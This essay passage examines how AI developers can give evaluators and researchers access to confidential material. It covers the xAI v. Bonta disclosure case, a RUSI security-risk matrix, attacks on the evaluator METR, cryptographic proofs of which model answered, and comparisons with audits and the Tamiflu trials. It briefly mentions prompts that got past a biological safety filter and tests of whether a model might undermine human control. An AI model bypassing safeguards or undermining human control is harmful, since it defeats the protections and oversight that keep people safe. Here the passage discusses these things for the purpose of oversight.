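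In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to suspend AB 2013, a state law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used for training. xAI had sued, arguing that the law, which took effect on January 1, violated its right to free speech and would force it to reveal trade secrets. The judge ruled that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*).

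xAI's trade-secret argument relied on the US Constitution's ban on taking private property without compensation. According to PPC Land, xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret, and the court found its claim too abstract. Hattingh, a legal commentator, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries. That makes it harder to believe that any summary must reveal valuable secrets, though a company could avoid revealing them by keeping its summary vague enough.

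The ruling was only preliminary, and xAI appealed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed with the appeals court in July. The institute argued that such laws can break technology companies' monopoly on information about their own systems. A win for California would not establish that a state could make a developer publish its exact data mixture, because the case concerns high-level summaries.

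Older American cases suggest such a law would be risky. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a pesticide maker's test data could be property. But it held that disclosure was not a taking if the company had submitted the data knowing the disclosure rules, in exchange for permission to sell. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A law that gives secrets to a regulator, or to researchers who must keep them confidential, would probably be easier to defend than one that makes them public.

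In all these settings, it helps to require companies to be specific about their confidentiality claims. Under the DSA, a company that cites confidentiality in an amendment request must substantiate the claim. xAI lost its first round largely because it had not substantiated its own.

### Secrecy to slow down rivals

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's November 2026 assessment to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", as METR quotes it. The motive could be commercial, since every company would like its rivals to be slower, but it could also be safety. Brinsa recalls that in September Dario Amodei had argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and had called on the industry to slow down. If Amodei is right about the danger, a research technique that speeds up other laboratories is harmful even if Anthropic loses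 no customers.

Trade secrecy is a convincing reason to withhold some kinds of information and a weak one for others. A description of how Anthropic made its training runs cheaper would directly help a competitor. Anthropic let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which wouldn't give a competitor that kind of help. The case for withholding estimates of algorithmic progress is less clear. A competitor couldn't reproduce an approach from an estimate alone, but it might decide to invest in the same approach after seeing one. METR also found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so at least some of the redacted material was probably quite specific.

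In August, Anthropic privately admitted that the speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of two. This admission was missing from the public version of the report, though it contains nothing about how to speed up research. Anthropic had the right to redact it from METR's publications in November and did not, so it can hardly have been a dangerous secret three months earlier.

Secrecy also harms safety. If AI is speeding up its own development, governments need good evidence of this to decide whether to intervene, and other developers need it to decide whether to slow down. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. A redaction might therefore delay a competitor by a month but also delay the rules that would restrain all developers.

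Where the reason is sound, it justifies withholding the material from people who build AI models or might pass it to them. METR doesn't build frontier models, and Anthropic showed METR the evidence, which is consistent with the company's explanation. An evaluator whose staff often leave for competing laboratories would be a greater risk, as would a consultancy that advises several developers at once. Contracts could reduce some of this risk by restricting what former evaluators may work on, but such terms would make it harder to recruit good evaluators.

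### Theft, leaks and hacked evaluators

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined the security risks in much more detail. They wrote the study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of security failure. These are some of the ratings, with a dash where the matrix has none:

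| Access to | Stealing or copying the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leaks | Stolen logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium |
| Internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
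| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means that the access is the main way to carry out the attack and that the attack would be much harder without it. The rating doesn't measure how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do. Sending prompts gets a "high" for bypassing safeguards, but every customer can send prompts, so keeping researchers out would prevent almost none of that risk. Reading a model's internals gets a "high" for theft, and a single successful theft could be irreversible. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings only indicative, and a developer that used the matrix as a checklist for refusing requests would be misusing it.

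The matrix also has no row for usage records, incident logs or the minutes of release decisions, which researchers need to check many claims about deployment and company conduct. These records can be sensitive too, but someone who stole them could not use them to run the model.

The best evidence that researcher access can lead to stolen weights is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Approving the recipients did not protect the weights once they had copies. The leak is a strong argument against giving out weights, but it is little evidence about the risk of letting researchers inspect a model on a machine they can't copy from. Most of the study's other examples did not involve researchers. In one, US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing details of the company's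 AI computing infrastructure.

Test results can be dangerous even when the weights are safe. An evaluator's notes might contain the prompts that got past a biological filter, or a transcript in which the model corrected a mistake in a weapons procedure. Publishing the prompts could help someone repeat the attack before the company had fixed the filter, so it makes sense to withhold them for a while. That doesn't justify withholding the success rate, which would usually be harmless to publish.

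Attackers may also target the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key for accessing public models and used a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. A university department with no security staff would presumably be an easier target, especially if it held a developer's secrets on its own computers.

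The last major risk is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. An evaluator could do it too, and access to reasoning traces or word probabilities would make it easier. But distillation takes a very large number of answers, far more than the 800 conversations a researcher might request to check an error rate. Hurel and colleagues suggest limiting API access and reviewing query patterns, which should catch an attempt fairly easily.

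### The safeguards and their costs

On-site work protects weights and training methods best, because they never leave the company's systems. METR's six staff at Anthropic work this way, on company hardware. However, very few people can take part. Those who do may not be able to use their own tools, and they rely on the company for everything from software to door passes. Working beside its employees every day might also make them more reluctant to criticise it.

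Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies and evaluators log and review sessions. This would help catch a thief, but it would also let the company see what the evaluators were looking for. An independent party could keep the logs and open them only if somebody suspected a theft.

Vetting staff is cheaper if it involves only a background check. A government security clearance can take months and often excludes foreigners, so requiring one would shut out many of the academics eligible for access under the DSA. Neither a background check nor a clearance protects against an honest person falling for a fake login page. Hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically protect better against this, cost little and exclude nobody.

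Companies may also want evaluators to destroy their data after the work ends, another measure that Hurel and colleagues list. Destroying the data limits what a hacker could later steal, but it also prevents anyone from rechecking the evaluators' analysis. Keeping a sealed copy on the company's own systems, with a recorded digital fingerprint to reveal any later change, would avoid most of this problem.

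Staged disclosure gives the company time to fix a flaw before the public learns about it. Security researchers have long worked this way, and the EU's code of practice normally limits the delay to 30 business days. During the delay, customers keep using a product with a flaw they don't know about. Commercial redactions could also expire. Details of how Anthropic trained a model in 2026 will probably be worth far less to competitors in 2028, but by then they will be too late to influence most decisions about that model.

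METR's right to say when a company has redacted something does almost no harm to an honest company. That right let METR tell readers, in its review of Anthropic's August report, that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. But readers can't judge from a notice whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the hidden evidence, so they still have to trust METR.

Unredacted reports to regulators let a second body check that judgement. The regulator can compare the full report with the public one and object if the cuts make the public version misleading. But it would need secure systems and enough expert staff, and holding several developers' secrets would make it a very attractive target. Developers can reasonably ask about its security before sending it anything. These concerns are a reason to fund the regulator properly, because someone outside the company has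 to be able to see the whole document.

### Proving which model answered

Some checks don't require researchers to see secrets. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic way to prove which model answered a prompt. The developer first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The developer can then attach to any reply a proof that exactly those weights produced it. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning that whoever checks it learns nothing more about the weights.

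Anthropic built a prototype called FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters whose weights are public. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prepare the commitment, once per model | About 39 minutes |
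| Download the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Download the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) | 18.78 MB |
| Check that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Extra computing for the developer | About 72 times the normal amount per chip, or 94 times under the heaviest load |

A developer couldn't afford this for every reply to every customer, but a researcher needs only a sample. Suppose a company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies. A researcher picks 300 replies at random, after the company has sent them, and demands a proof for each:

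chance of catching at least one substitution = 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%

At 72 times the usual computing per reply, proving 300 replies would take about as much computing as serving 21,600 ordinary ones, which is trivial for a large developer. If each request had 1,024 tokens, the researcher would download about 5.6 gigabytes of proofs and check them in under an hour and a half.

This would have helped Steel and colleagues, who could not tell whether ChatGPT's results differed between the app and the API because the two used different models. It would also let the public confirm that a company had released the model its evaluators tested and not a later version. Participants at a workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) paid particular attention to that use, partly because developers have their own reasons to want it. The same proof would reveal tampering by an insider.

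The method identifies the model but would not show whether a separate safety filter was running, which was the point in dispute when Anthropic questioned the test of Claude's election answers. Pogorelec also reports that the developers don't guarantee that their paper, computer-verified protocol and working code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. FlashProve's cost on a closed frontier model has yet to be shown.

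Future methods may need less computation. Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir (2026) write in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing proof systems could take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and they propose a lighter kind. For now, provable inference is good enough for spot checks, and developers could reasonably offer it to evaluators before offering it to customers.

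### Auditors and drug trials

Other industries routinely let outsiders examine confidential material. Financial auditors read contracts, customer accounts and bank records that a company would not want its competitors to see. They keep the details confidential and publish an opinion on the accounts. In the United States, a public oversight board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Banks and weapons manufacturers operate under such an arrangement, so frontier developers would struggle to explain why their secrets are too valuable for a similar one.

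Confidential access doesn't guarantee a good audit, however. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before it collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. Journalists at the *Financial Times* had raised doubts long before the collapse. An auditor with full access can still fail to ask the right question, which is a good reason to let people outside the audit see some of the evidence too.

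Medicine goes further, because academics can sometimes reanalyse the evidence behind a drug. The best-known case is Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments stockpiled in case of a pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. Much of the evidence that it prevented serious complications came from a 2003 paper that pooled ten trials by Roche, the drug's manufacturer. Eight of those trials had never been published in full in a journal.

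In 2009 reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, asked Roche for the data. Roche offered it under a confidentiality agreement that would have required the reviewers to keep the agreement itself secret, and they refused. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, campaigned for the data's release, and in 2013 Roche handed over the full trial reports.

The reviewers' analysis, published in 2014, covered 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours, from about 7 days to 6.3. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital, and it made nausea and vomiting more common.

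Access to the data did not end the argument. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, whose funding came originally from Roche, used individual patient records and did find fewer hospital admissions among treated people with confirmed flu. But by then the disagreement was mostly about how to analyse the trials, which is much better than disagreeing about whether anyone can see them.

The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Patents protected Tamiflu, so a competitor who read the trial reports still couldn't legally sell a copy. AI developers rely much more on secrecy, and a full account of how they trained a model may be the most valuable thing they own. Leaked details of an AI model might also help someone make a weapon, while a leaked trial report would at worst violate patients' privacy. Finally, Tamiflu was the same drug in 2014 as in the original trials. After a wait of more than four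 years, data about an AI model would be of little use, because the company would have replaced the model several times.

Medical researchers also agree reasonably well on what to measure, such as the number of days a patient has a fever. But Cotra doubts that anyone has a settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. The full record of such a test might only show researchers that the result is hard to interpret. That would still be worth knowing if the company had presented the result as clear evidence of safety.

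The comparison with drug trials holds only for results. A trial report records what happened when people took the drug, not how the drug is made. Developers could similarly report how a model behaved in its safety tests without disclosing how they trained it.

### What should stay closed

On this evidence, the two objections justify quite different treatment for different material:

| Material | Publish it? | Let approved researchers use it remotely? | Let evaluators see it on site? |
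|---|---|---|---|
| Incident counts, error rates, summary test results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records of release decisions, detailed results of ordinary tests | With redactions | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts that still defeat a safeguard, dangerous transcripts | Not until the danger has passed | Rarely | Yes |
| Training methods, data mixtures, computing plans | No | Rarely | Yes, with limits on working for rivals |
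| Weights and internals of closed models | No | Only through tools that can't export the weights | Yes |

The risk of theft and the value of training methods are sufficient reasons not to publish the material in the last two rows of the table. Publishing it would be reckless for the most dangerous models and unfair to the company for many others. The risk that an evaluator will be hacked rules out only remote access, since the evaluator can work on the company's machines on site. None of these concerns justifies withholding incident counts or error rates. A company that refuses to release those is mostly protecting itself from embarrassment, unless it can name a specific harm that releasing them would cause.

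Each developer can host perhaps a few dozen people on site. Most academics will therefore never see a closed model's weights, and the public will have to rely on a small number of evaluators and regulators to check claims that depend on those weights. A wider right of access could do the most good with the least risk if it covered the material in the first two rows of the table, which would be enough to test many of the claims in a system card.
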